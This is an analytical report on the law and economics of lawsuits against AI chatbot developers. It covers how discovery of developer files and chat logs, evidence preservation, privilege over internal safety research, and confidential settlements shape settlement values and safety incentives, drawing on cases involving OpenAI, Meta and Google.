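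These limits make secrecy more expensive for the developer. In the running example, an even split costs it $5.25m if it makes a confidential offer outside the Florida-type rule, and $4.41m if it makes an open, formal offer that the plaintiff refuses. But the developer can get both secrecy and the lower cost by making an open offer that it expects her to refuse, waiting 30 days, and then negotiating in private while she still risks having to pay its lawyers. No rule described here prevents the private agreement from requiring silence.

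## Does access to a developer's files lead to settlement?

Access to a developer's files can make a settlement more or less likely, depending on what the files contain and what it costs to search them. A plaintiff who turns down an early offer in order to see the files is betting that they will strengthen her case.

### What a plaintiff usually lacks

A family suing over a chatbot normally starts with the evidence the user left on his phone or in his account, and the developer holds the rest.

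| Record | What the family may have at the start | What the record could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Conversations on a phone or in an account they can open | What the chatbot told the user, and what he told it |
| Model version | The product's name | Whether he was using a version with a known fault |
| Safety test results | A published summary, if there is one | That the developer knew of the risk, or that a safety claim was false |
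| Internal warnings | Nothing, unless an employee has spoken out | That staff asked for a safeguard and managers refused |
| Launch records | Press reports | That the company cut its testing short |

The version matters because developers often update the model behind a product without changing its name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. The first eight suits in the San Francisco proceeding all concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, according to the petition to the San Francisco Superior Court. Each family needs dated logs and release records to show which version the user had.

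Plaintiffs may not know whom to sue. The Raines' complaint lists ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors as defendants. The other seven plaintiffs plan to add people as defendants once discovery reveals who they are.

Plaintiffs may also be unable to get chat logs, especially when the victim was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg of Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate sued OpenAI and complained that the company would not hand over his full chat history (Fortune, 2025). An excerpt can mislead in favor of either side. In the Raine case, OpenAI itself relied on the full history, arguing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

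### Limits on what a court will order

A federal judge decides whether a discovery request is proportionate by weighing the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. Most of these factors favor disclosure in a suit over a death against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A request for every email that mentions safety would probably still fail, but a request for one model's test results on conversations about self-harm should succeed.

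Protective orders often have tiers, and the strictest, "attorneys' eyes only", keeps material from the plaintiff. A mother who sued might then have to decide on a $5m offer without reading the documents that would show whether it is a good one. Her lawyer could advise her to refuse but could not tell her exactly why.

Courts protect source code and training data even more tightly. Typically the other side's experts may inspect them only on a computer that the producing company controls, and may copy or print very little. In the newspapers' copyright suit against OpenAI, for example, the company supplied two virtual machines for searching its training data, and in November 2024 its engineers erased search results stored on one of them. The newspapers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate, but they had to redo a lot of work.

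An injured user's expert will often want a working copy of the model version he used more than she wants the code, so that she can send it the same messages and see how often it gives a dangerous reply. If the developer has retired that version, she can run this test only if someone kept a copy.

### Two accounts of why discovery leads to settlement

On one account, discovery brings the two sides' estimates together. In the running example, the settlement range is $5m to $5.5m. Suppose a damaging document raises the developer's estimate of the plaintiff's chance from 35% to 60%, the same as her own. Ignoring what each side has already spent, the most it would pay becomes:

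(0.60 × $10m) + $2m = $8m

If her estimate stayed at 60%, an even split would now give her $6.5m. Clean files also help the parties settle. If a thorough search found nothing and her estimate fell to 35%, she would accept as little as $2.5m, and an even split would give her $4m.

A developer's own document can change its estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, because its lawyers may not have known about the document, or may have known but doubted that she would find it. In the second case, suppose she would win 60% of the time with the document and 30% without it, and the developer thinks she has a one-in-six chance of getting it. The developer would then estimate her chance of winning at (1/6 × 60%) + (5/6 × 30%) = 35%. Once she has the document, the estimate rises to 60%, although the developer has learned nothing new about its product.

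The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1989 that a defendant with good evidence has a reason to share it voluntarily, because the plaintiff will then lower her demand. She can treat silence as a bad sign. In theory, compulsory discovery then adds little, but a developer can share its three best test results and withhold the fourth. The plaintiff's power to demand all the results makes the voluntary disclosure believable.

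A damaging document can also prevent a settlement. It will usually raise the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning as well, say to 80%, and it may raise the award, because American juries can add punitive damages when a company knowingly ignored a danger. If the award would be $10m, she would want at least $7m and the developer would pay up to $8m, so they could settle. If it would be $20m, she would want at least $15m and the developer would pay at most $14m, so they could not.

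Evidence from Taiwan supports the last step of that argument. Huang, Chen and Lin (2010), in *An Empirical Investigation of Settlement and Litigation*, compared labour disputes that settled, were dropped by workers or went to court. Higher stakes made settlement less likely, and workers who did settle recovered a smaller share of what they had claimed. The study concerns the size of claims rather than access to documents, and a wage dispute differs greatly from a suit over a child's death.

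On the other account, discovery leads to settlement because it is expensive. Suppose both sides think the plaintiff has only a 5% chance of winning $10m, and a trial would cost her $300,000 because she shares lawyers with other plaintiffs. A trial is then worth $200,000 to her (0.05 × $10m − $0.3m). The developer would pay up to $2.5m to avoid a trial, since it expects to lose $0.5m in damages and spend $2m on legal costs. If they settle halfway between those two amounts, she gets $1.35m, nearly seven times what she could expect from a trial.

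The two accounts place settlement at different times, which matters to anyone outside the case. The threat of expense is greatest before the search begins. If searching its files takes $1.2m of the developer's $2m budget, it would afterwards pay at most $1.3m to end the same weak case. The two sides' estimates move closer together only after the plaintiff has read the documents. A developer that settles to save money therefore does so before any outsider has seen its safety tests, while one that settles because of the evidence does so after the plaintiff has seen them.

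Coordinating lawsuits gives a developer less reason to settle weak claims just to avoid the cost of discovery. If one $1.2m search served all 33 San Francisco suits, it would cost about $36,000 per suit. The developer would still have to collect medical and family records separately in each case.

### What discovery costs

Companies have complained for decades that the expense of discovery forces them to pay for bad claims. The Institute for Legal Reform, an affiliate of the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote in *The Centre Cannot Hold* (2010) that plaintiffs' lawyers "routinely burden defendants with costly discovery requests". It cited a congressional report that put discovery at roughly 80% of the cost of securities fraud cases. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants, made a similar case to the committee on federal court rules in *Litigation Cost Survey of Major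 Companies* (2010). The large companies that answered its survey had produced an average of almost 5 million pages in major cases that went to trial in 2008, and fewer than 5,000 of those pages became exhibits.

The American Bar Association's Section of Litigation surveyed its members and found that 83% thought litigation costs forced cases to settle that should not settle on their merits. Most respondents (82%) thought discovery was too expensive, including 61% of plaintiffs' lawyers. The median respondent estimated that discovery made up 70% of the cost of cases that do not reach trial, and thought 50% would be about right.

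Plaintiffs' lawyers reply that these complaints describe a few enormous cases. The best support for this reply is *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging, 2009), conducted for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Lee and Willging asked each lawyer about one recently closed case, and nearly half of those invited replied. In cases with some discovery, the median total cost, including lawyers' fees, was $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. Discovery made up 20% of plaintiffs' costs and 27% of defendants'. It came to 1.6% of what was at stake for the median plaintiff and 3.3% for the median defendant, which is too little to force many settlements.

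The gap between 70% and 27% probably comes from the questions. The bar association asked lawyers about cases in general, which likely made them think of the memorable ones. Lee and Willging's method is better for finding out what normally happens. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) reports that an attempt to repeat their survey a decade later failed because only 91 lawyers replied.

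But suits over chatbots are unusual. Defendants at the 95th percentile in Lee and Willging's survey spent $300,000, far below the $2m in the running example. According to the San Francisco petition, the first eight cases would need depositions (sworn interviews before trial) of at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. The companies' complaint therefore fits AI suits better than litigation as a whole.

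Litigation costs grow more slowly than claims, though. In the Federal Judicial Center's follow-up analysis, *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases*, a 1% larger claim was associated with about 0.25% higher costs, so a claim ten times as large would cost only about 1.8 times as much to fight. Discovery costs should therefore distort settlements most in small claims, such as those under SB 243, and least in claims over a death.

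Courts have tried limiting discovery directly. In the 1990s ten federal districts had to adopt new case management practices, and RAND compared them with ten others. Shorter deadlines for discovery were associated with fewer lawyer hours. Utah went further in 2011, capping discovery by the size of the claim and requiring each side to hand over, without being asked, the evidence it planned to use. The National Center for State Courts (2015) compared Utah cases filed before and after the change and found that the later ones ended sooner and had fewer disputes over discovery. The study had no comparison group, so other changes over the same years could explain part of the difference.

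Neither study shows whether settlements came closer to what the claims were worth, which is the main question for AI cases. Utah's caps would also fit those cases badly. In its largest category, claims of $300,000 or more, each side normally gets 30 hours to question witnesses about the facts. Questioning twenty company employees for two hours each would take 40 hours.

### The order for 20 million chat logs

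The leading ruling on AI evidence comes from a copyright dispute, not an injury case. The New York Times and other publishers allege that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on their articles without permission, and they wanted its logs to see how often it reproduced them. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI had offered to search those logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026, and the National Law Review (2026) called it a significant victory for the plaintiffs.

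OpenAI objected mainly on the grounds of its users' privacy. Wang answered that removing identifying details and applying the existing protective order would protect users enough. She also rejected the argument that producing the logs was too burdensome, since the company stores "tens of billions" of them, as Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports. The sample was at most 0.1% of that total.

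A random sample of chat logs would also help an injured user show that his case was not a freak event. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts. A sample of 20 million messages would include about 10,000 of these, enough to measure how often the chatbot responded badly. In the same announcement, OpenAI said its newest model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide, and a plaintiff's expert could use the sample to compare that figure with real use.

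A judge might be more cautious in such a case, because someone who describes a suicide attempt to a chatbot often mentions a town, a school or a parent's illness, and can still be recognised after their name is removed. A plaintiff would do better to ask for a smaller sample, which an independent expert could read and score under the court's supervision.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal, along with another 88 million logs from before the company installed a filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Plaintiffs in injury cases will surely cite that order when they ask for executives' private notes about a launch.

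### Discovery in the suits over deaths

Developers can also seek discovery from the people suing them. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial service, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. A company that disputes what caused a suicide has a legitimate reason to ask about the rest of the teenager's life. But a request like that makes continuing the suit more painful for the family, and so lowers the amount it would accept to settle.

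The most important ruling so far concerns publication. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases already had the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, but OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted them kept under seal. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's right of access, and ordered the release of the conversations on 8 December. She allowed narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested, for material such as advice on making weapons.

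OpenAI had also invoked the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that stops providers of email and similar services from disclosing what their users write. The law has no exception for civil lawsuits. If it covered chatbots, a shooting victim might never get the attacker's logs from the developer. Corley held only that OpenAI had failed to show that the law applied, so another company could make the same argument with better support.

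Publishing a developer's files can reduce what it would pay to settle. Suppose a developer would pay an extra $1m to keep its logs private. In the running example, that would raise the most it would pay from $5.5m to $6.5m. Once a judge releases the logs, it would no longer pay the extra $1m, unless it has other files it wants to keep private.

### When the evidence is missing

A company may routinely delete data until it reasonably expects a lawsuit, when it must start keeping relevant material. OpenAI says it removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. A parent who learns after two months that a child had been deleting chats may therefore be unable to recover them. With dozens of suits pending, plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI should now expect litigation whenever its systems flag a user as suicidal, and should keep that user's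 logs. Courts have not settled whether the duty extends that far.

The duty was far broader in the copyright case, where Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The digital rights group EFF objected that the order disregarded the privacy of millions of people with no connection to the case. Wang lifted it in October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*), but the logs already saved remain accessible. Some deleted conversations from the months at issue in the San Francisco suits may survive only because newspapers were suing over copyright.

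In federal court, if a party loses electronic evidence because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and nothing can replace it, the judge may order whatever is needed to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to that party, or enter judgment against it, only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. That intent is hard to prove when the deletion was automatic.

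A presumption alone is also a weak deterrent. In the running example, the damaging document raises the developer's expected cost from $5.5m to $8m, so destroying it would save $2.5m if nobody noticed. If somebody did notice, and the jury presumed the document was damaging, the cost would return to about $8m, no more than if the developer had kept it. The threat of losing the whole case works better. If a developer caught destroying evidence had to pay $12m, destroying the document would raise its expected cost once the chance of being caught exceeded about 38%. Employees who destroy evidence also risk prosecution, which probably deters them more than any jury instruction.

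The publishers have asked for sanctions against OpenAI. In July 2026, Law360 reported, they accused it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its data for their content. They argue that an employee's deposition contradicted what the company had told them earlier. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), and says it limits access to logs to protect its users. No ruling had been reported by early December.

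### American discovery and European disclosure

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a European claimant has the advantage that courts presume a defect when the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence, even if she cannot prove that it meant to hide anything. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the manufacturer still has, so lawful deletion may defeat her claim as it would an American plaintiff's. She also has to describe the evidence she wants, and most continental courts do not let her lawyers question the company's engineers under oath before trial. England lies between the American and continental systems, since each side must normally disclose documents that harm its own case even if the other side has not asked for them by name.

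The American process gives a developer more reason than the German one does to keep its public claims in line with its files. An American plaintiff can find a contradiction in an email she had never heard of, and much more money depends on it. In the running example, a document that raises her chance of winning by 25 percentage points adds $2.5m to the expected value of her claim. German courts usually award a bereaved parent around €10,000 for grief, so the same document would add only about €2,500 to that part of a German claim.

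The pressure to settle in the United States is weaker than those figures suggest, because it depends on the plaintiff surviving a motion to dismiss and then refusing to settle before she sees the files. Europe's narrower procedure gives developers a reason to publish less about their safety testing. If a developer has stated publicly that its chatbot passed its suicide-prevention tests, a claimant knows which tests to ask the court for; otherwise she has to guess.

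## Does the risk of disclosure in court discourage safety research and records?

A developer that tests its chatbot for dangerous replies creates documents that a plaintiff can later demand in discovery. If a test finds a danger and someone is then hurt, the result is evidence that the developer knew about the danger. It supports a claim for failure to warn and may persuade a jury to add punitive damages. Companies and their lawyers have long argued that discovery puts the firms that look hardest for problems at a disadvantage. To reduce its legal risk, a developer might run fewer tests, put less in writing, or have its lawyers commission the research so that it can withhold the results as legal advice.

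### The price of knowing and of not knowing

Suppose a flaw in a chatbot would harm ten users, and each would sue for $10m. As in the running example, the developer puts each plaintiff's chance of winning at 35% and spends $2m on each suit. A test would reveal the flaw and allow a partial fix that would protect three users. The other seven could show that the developer knew about the flaw, which would raise their chance of winning to 60%.

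| Developer's choice | Suits | Expected cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 | $5.5m | $55m |
| Test and partial fix | 7 | $8m | $56m |
| Test and partial fix, if punitive damages double the award | 7 | $14m | $98m |
| No test, if juries count that as carelessness | 10 | $7m | $70m |

The test spares three people but leaves the developer $1m worse off, before counting the cost of the test. It would pay for itself if the fix protected four of the ten people, or seven with punitive damages.

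The usual reply is that ignorance is no defence. American courts hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court added that a manufacturer has a duty to test its product. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which a failure to test raises each plaintiff's chance of winning to 50%. Without punitive damages, testing would be cheaper if the increase exceeded one percentage point. With punitive damages, the increase would have to exceed 43 points, so the reply is much weaker where juries punish companies for what they knew.

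Records can also help a developer in court. If it tested carefully and found nothing, the results are its best proof of reasonable care, and a developer without records has to rely on its employees' memories. Two months after the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published its estimate of how many ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a pending suit does not always stop a company from publishing safety data.

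The reply works best for tests that other developers already run. A large company that never checked how its chatbot answers a suicidal user would struggle to explain why. New kinds of harm, such as emotional dependence that develops over months of conversation, most need research, but the reply is weaker for them because a plaintiff has no standard test to point to.

### Meta's research on young users

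Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, provides the fullest record of a company weighing research against the risk of exposure. On 14 September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked documents, that Meta's own research had found Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The next day Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, emailed colleagues to ask whether Meta should change its approach to such research. Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", he wrote, and he thought this had worked well for Apple. Two executives replied that the work should continue, though one suggested narrowing it. Meta chose to centralise its research teams rather than disband them. The emails appear in Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of a report by The Verge. A Meta spokesman told The Verge that the company was proud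 of its research and still used it to improve its products. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that Meta dramatically cut back internal research after the leaks.

Zuckerberg was complaining about leaks and bad press, so his email is only weak evidence about the effect of lawsuits. Current and former researchers made more direct allegations to Congress in September 2025. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports their claim that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on the safety of Meta's virtual reality products. A letter published by Senator Blackburn's office repeats a claim that researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. TechYes reported that Meta called the examples cherry-picked and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual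 reality division.

A month later, a court examined similar conduct in the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over the safety of its products for teenagers. Meta had handed over four internal documents and then taken them back, claiming attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's exchanges with its lawyers secret. The privilege does not cover advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct.

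In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court reviewed documents from Meta and ruled on 23 October 2025 that the company had to produce them. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use the findings. According to a third, lawyers tried to block or redesign research because of the risk of lawsuits. Meta was already facing suits over teenagers' mental health at the time. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on the advice to obscure its liability, but she did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

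Two California courts read the same documents and reached the opposite conclusion. The federal court found that Meta still had the earlier versions of the edited documents, so nobody had destroyed evidence (Berman 2026, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*). It let Meta keep the lawyers' advice secret but ordered the company to hand over those versions. A state judge in Los Angeles held that attorney-client privilege covers advice about the direction of future research and whether to publish it, as long as the company does not destroy or conceal evidence.

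Under the Los Angeles ruling, if a developer's lawyers advised it to stop studying a danger, a plaintiff could show that the research stopped but not what the lawyers had said. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce* (2026) defends that result. It argues that companies routinely ask lawyers how to reduce legal risk, and that lawyers properly warn employees who are only guessing against writing phrases such as "this is negligence". The District's highest court let Williams's order stand on 16 July 2026, holding only that she had made no "clear and indisputable" error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

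One result of such advice emerged in August 2026, when 29 states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. In 2023 Instagram staff had prepared slides on teenage safety for Adam Mosseri, who runs the app. Lawyers cut the figures from the slides, including one showing that teenagers saw eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate. One employee guessed in a chat that the lawyers "don't want a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify, according to MLex (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the lawyers had given business advice, which attorney-client privilege does not cover, and let the states use the whole chat.

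Mosseri testified that the edits were "news to me" and that he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information. According to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, the design director, Francesco Fogu, said he had given the executives the figures aloud and that the slides linked to reports containing them. He also credited the meeting with producing Instagram's restricted accounts for teenagers. So the figures probably reached the executives, but in a form that was easier to overlook.

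Meta settled with the states later that month for what it put at $18bn. The campaign group EPIC notes that the states had relied heavily on Meta's own research, which fits the argument that having such research is dangerous. But the states also made heavy use of the lawyers' edits, so trying to limit the record also created damaging evidence. Using lawyers to keep research secret has become riskier too. In September a federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

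### Google's deleted chats

The findings against Google concern records rather than research. Its internal chat system deleted many conversations after 24 hours unless an employee chose to save them, and Google kept that setting after app makers and others sued over its app store. Judge James Donato found in March 2023 that Google trained employees to "Communicate with Care", and some of them worried openly in messages about disclosure in litigation, according to eDiscovery Today's *Google Sanctioned for Google Chat Spoliation* (2023). Winston & Strawn's *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences* quotes his conclusion that Google "intended to subvert the discovery process". Legal Dive reports that Google had told him it could not change the setting for individual employees, which he found was not truthful.

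Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the plaintiffs had lost nothing important, since they had a mass of emails, contracts and strategy papers. The filing is among the documents collected by Edelman, a critic of the company, in *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*. Donato made Google pay the plaintiffs' legal fees for that dispute and later allowed the jury to assume that the missing chats were unfavourable to Google.

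Two other judges criticised Google over its missing chats but did not sanction it. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail. He imposed no sanctions because he could rule against the company without the chats, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. Judge Leonie Brinkema did the same in April 2025, although she thought Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reports.

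These were antitrust cases, and none of the three judges found that Google had avoided studying a danger. But the rulings show that a large company will shape its everyday record-keeping around discovery. If an AI developer's engineers discussed a failed safeguard in messages that delete automatically, a plaintiff would find little evidence of the discussion, and the developer's own staff would have little to learn from a year later.

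### Attempts to measure the effect

No study appears to have measured whether AI developers test less, or put less in writing, because they fear discovery. This would be difficult because companies leave few records of research they decide against. Researchers in other fields have mostly studied the opposite change, looking for an increase in reporting after lawmakers protect reports.

Aviation has the best-known example of protected safety reporting. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The regulator generally does not fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but nobody knows how many it would receive without the protection. It also protects individuals from their regulator, whereas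 the worry about AI developers is that companies will be sued.

Airlines also run their own reporting schemes, and courts have disagreed about whether crash victims' families can see the reports. A federal court in Florida protected the reports from disclosure in 1997, after a crash near Cali in Colombia. A federal court in Kentucky ordered disclosure in 2008, after a crash at Lexington. Airlines kept the schemes going, so the risk of discovery was evidently not enough to end them.

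Two studies found little evidence that stronger protection from disclosure in court encourages organizations to look for or correct problems. American states let hospitals keep reviews of doctors' mistakes out of court, to varying degrees. Susan Scheutzow compared the states in 1999 and found no sign that hospitals with stronger protection reported disciplining more doctors. In the 1990s about two dozen states gave similar protection to companies' environmental audits. A 1998 study for the National Conference of State Legislatures found that companies in those states did not audit more than companies elsewhere. The states may differ in other ways that affected the results, but a large effect would probably have shown up.

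Being open about mistakes does not always bring more lawsuits either. The University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that the monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. Their study had no comparison group, and malpractice suits were also declining elsewhere in Michigan at the time.

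### What would protection hide?

The mildest existing protection is Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If a company makes a change that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person cannot use the change to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. She can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it. The rule limits only what a jury hears, so she can still obtain the records in discovery. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question also hold that the rule does not cover a company's investigation of the injury. The rule therefore keeps very little from injured people, but it does not protect a developer that is worried about its test results.

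California's version of the rule against using later repairs as evidence is narrower. The state supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability claims. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass manufacturer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more suits, just to keep a repair out of evidence. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT a month after the Raines sued. Under *Ault*, the Raines could cite those controls to prove defective design, but not negligence.

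A privilege for self-criticism would go much further, because it would keep a company's candid reviews of its own conduct from plaintiffs. A federal court in Washington protected a hospital's staff reviews this way in 1970, but most federal courts have since rejected or narrowed the privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect routine pre-accident safety reviews, reasoning that companies have plenty of reasons to conduct them without a privilege. In a chatbot suit, the privilege could cover an internal warning that managers ignored, which is often the evidence a family needs most.

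Congress has tried a conditional protection in lending. A bank that tests itself for discrimination, for instance by sending in people who pose as borrowers, can keep the results secret if it corrects any likely violations. Its loan files stay open to plaintiffs. A similar rule for AI would reward developers that fix what they find, but a user hurt before the fix would lose the best proof of the flaw. The rule would also suit AI badly because a rejected borrower can prove much of her case from the loan files, while an injured chatbot user may have only her own conversations and need the tests to show how often the same thing happens to others.

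A law protecting incident reports can hide much less evidence if it shields only the report itself. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send confidential reports of errors to outside safety organisations, while patients keep access to their medical records. A similar law for AI would keep a developer's report to a regulator out of court but leave the underlying chat logs, test results and emails open to discovery. SB 53 gives developers less protection than this, since plaintiffs can ask for the developer's copy of its incident reports.

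Two AI-specific ideas protect testing without hiding evidence. Under the Texas AI act, a company that finds its own violation through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) can have a defence against the attorney general. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers promise not to sue outside researchers, or close their accounts, for testing systems in good faith. This research would produce evidence that developers' lawyers could not edit. Under both ideas, plaintiffs in private suits could still use a developer's own test results against it, so the developer's potential liability would not fall.

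### When testing is compulsory

A legal duty to test stops developers from lawfully choosing not to look for dangers. In the ten-user example, courts might presume a defect when a developer skips a required test, as EU courts must when a product breaches a relevant safety requirement. If that raised each plaintiff's chance of winning to 80%, skipping the test would cost the developer $100m. Testing would cost slightly less, even with punitive damages. Publication also helps, because a warning that users can read before they are hurt weakens a later claim that the developer concealed the danger.

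Requiring every developer to run the same test would also address Zuckerberg's complaint that Meta looked worse than its rivals partly because, unlike them, it studied its own harms. No developer would then be the only one with a bad result.

A developer that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones. SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely let developers choose, and because both laws concern catastrophic risks, neither requires tests of how a chatbot answers a lonely teenager. Under Meta's settlement with the states, an independent auditor will check for most of the next ten years whether Meta is keeping to the terms and will publish summaries of its findings. But the auditor can see only nonprivileged material, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). A similar audit of an AI developer would miss any research that the company could still claim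 as privileged legal advice.

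## Do confidential settlements make products less safe?

A developer that settles confidentially pays partly to end the lawsuit and partly for the plaintiff's silence. That silence keeps the plaintiff's evidence from other injured people, who may need it to prove their own claims, and from customers, who might otherwise avoid the product. Economists have shown how this could lead a company to keep selling a more dangerous product, but nobody appears to have measured whether it does.

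### The price of silence

Suppose a chatbot has injured 20 people besides the one who is now suing, and each has lost $5m. Settling a claim that the injured person can prove costs the developer $5.5m, made up of $5m in compensation and $0.5m for its own lawyers. If the first plaintiff keeps her evidence secret, 30% of the others can prove that the chatbot caused their injuries. If she shares it, 50% can. The developer's bill for the 20 is then:

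with silence: 0.30 × 20 × $5.5m = $33m

without silence: 0.50 × 20 × $5.5m = $55m

In the running example, the plaintiff and the developer would settle for between $5m and $5.5m. Her silence is worth another $22m to the developer, so it would pay up to $27.5m for a settlement that included it. If they settled at the midpoint of the range, she would get $16.25m instead of $5.25m.

Four other people lose $14m between them as a result. They could have proved their claims with her evidence, and would have kept that much after paying their own lawyers $1.5m each. The remaining $8m is the legal cost of settling the four claims, which nobody now has to pay.

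The first plaintiff would rarely get such a large share, because she seldom knows how many other people the product has hurt. One family's silence is also worth little once other families' lawyers have the same documents. That may happen in San Francisco, where a single search of OpenAI's files could serve all 33 suits. Silence is worth most in the first suits over a new kind of harm, when other users know least about the danger.

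### Keeping or replacing a dangerous product

Daughety and Reinganum, in *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), modelled how secrecy affects the product itself. Their model has one firm and two periods, and it runs as follows:

1. The firm commits itself to open settlements. If it does not, everyone expects it to settle in secret.
2. It buys a technology without knowing how likely the product is to injure a customer. Its customers do not know either.
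3. Injured customers complain, and the firm compensates those who can prove their claims. The number of complaints tells the firm how dangerous the product is. Customers find out too if settlements are open.
4. The firm keeps the technology or pays for a new one, whose danger is again unknown.
5. It sells the product for a second period and settles the new claims.

As in the chatbot example, fewer injured customers can prove their claims when earlier settlements are secret.

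The firm's decision to replace a dangerous technology depends on how much of the cost of each injury it bears. Customers who know the risk pay less for a dangerous product, and the discount equals the losses they do not expect to recover. The firm therefore bears the whole cost, partly through settlements and partly through lower prices. In the example, each injury causes a $5m loss, and each provable claim adds $2m in legal fees. Because 50% of injuries lead to provable claims under openness and 30% under secrecy, the average cost per injury is $6m under openness ($5m + 50% × $2m) and $5.6m under secrecy ($5m + 30% × $2m). If a new technology costs $84m, an open firm will buy it if it prevents more than 14 injuries ($84m ÷ $6m), and a secretive firm if it prevents more than 15 ($84m ÷ $5.6m).

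A secretive firm thus keeps some products that an open firm would replace. When customers are informed, the two firms' thresholds for replacement differ by only one injury, because customers make the firm pay for the injuries that courts miss. The gap is much wider if customers know nothing of the risk or the victims are bystanders. The firm then counts only its own payouts, which are $2.75m per injury under openness (50% × $5.5m) and $1.65m under secrecy (30% × $5.5m). An open firm would replace the technology to prevent more than 30 injuries, while a secretive firm would do so only to prevent more than 50. Daughety and Reinganum also find that when bystanders are at risk, a firm replaces its technology too rarely under either policy, because it doesn't bear all of the bystanders' losses.

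### What wary customers will pay

Secrecy lowers an injured customer's chance of compensation, so customers should want a lower price. With two million customers and 20 expected injuries, the average customer expects to lose $32.50 after compensation under openness and $39.50 under secrecy. If each customer therefore pays $7 less, the firm loses $14m in revenue but saves $22m on claims. Its $8m gain equals the legal cost that both sides avoid.

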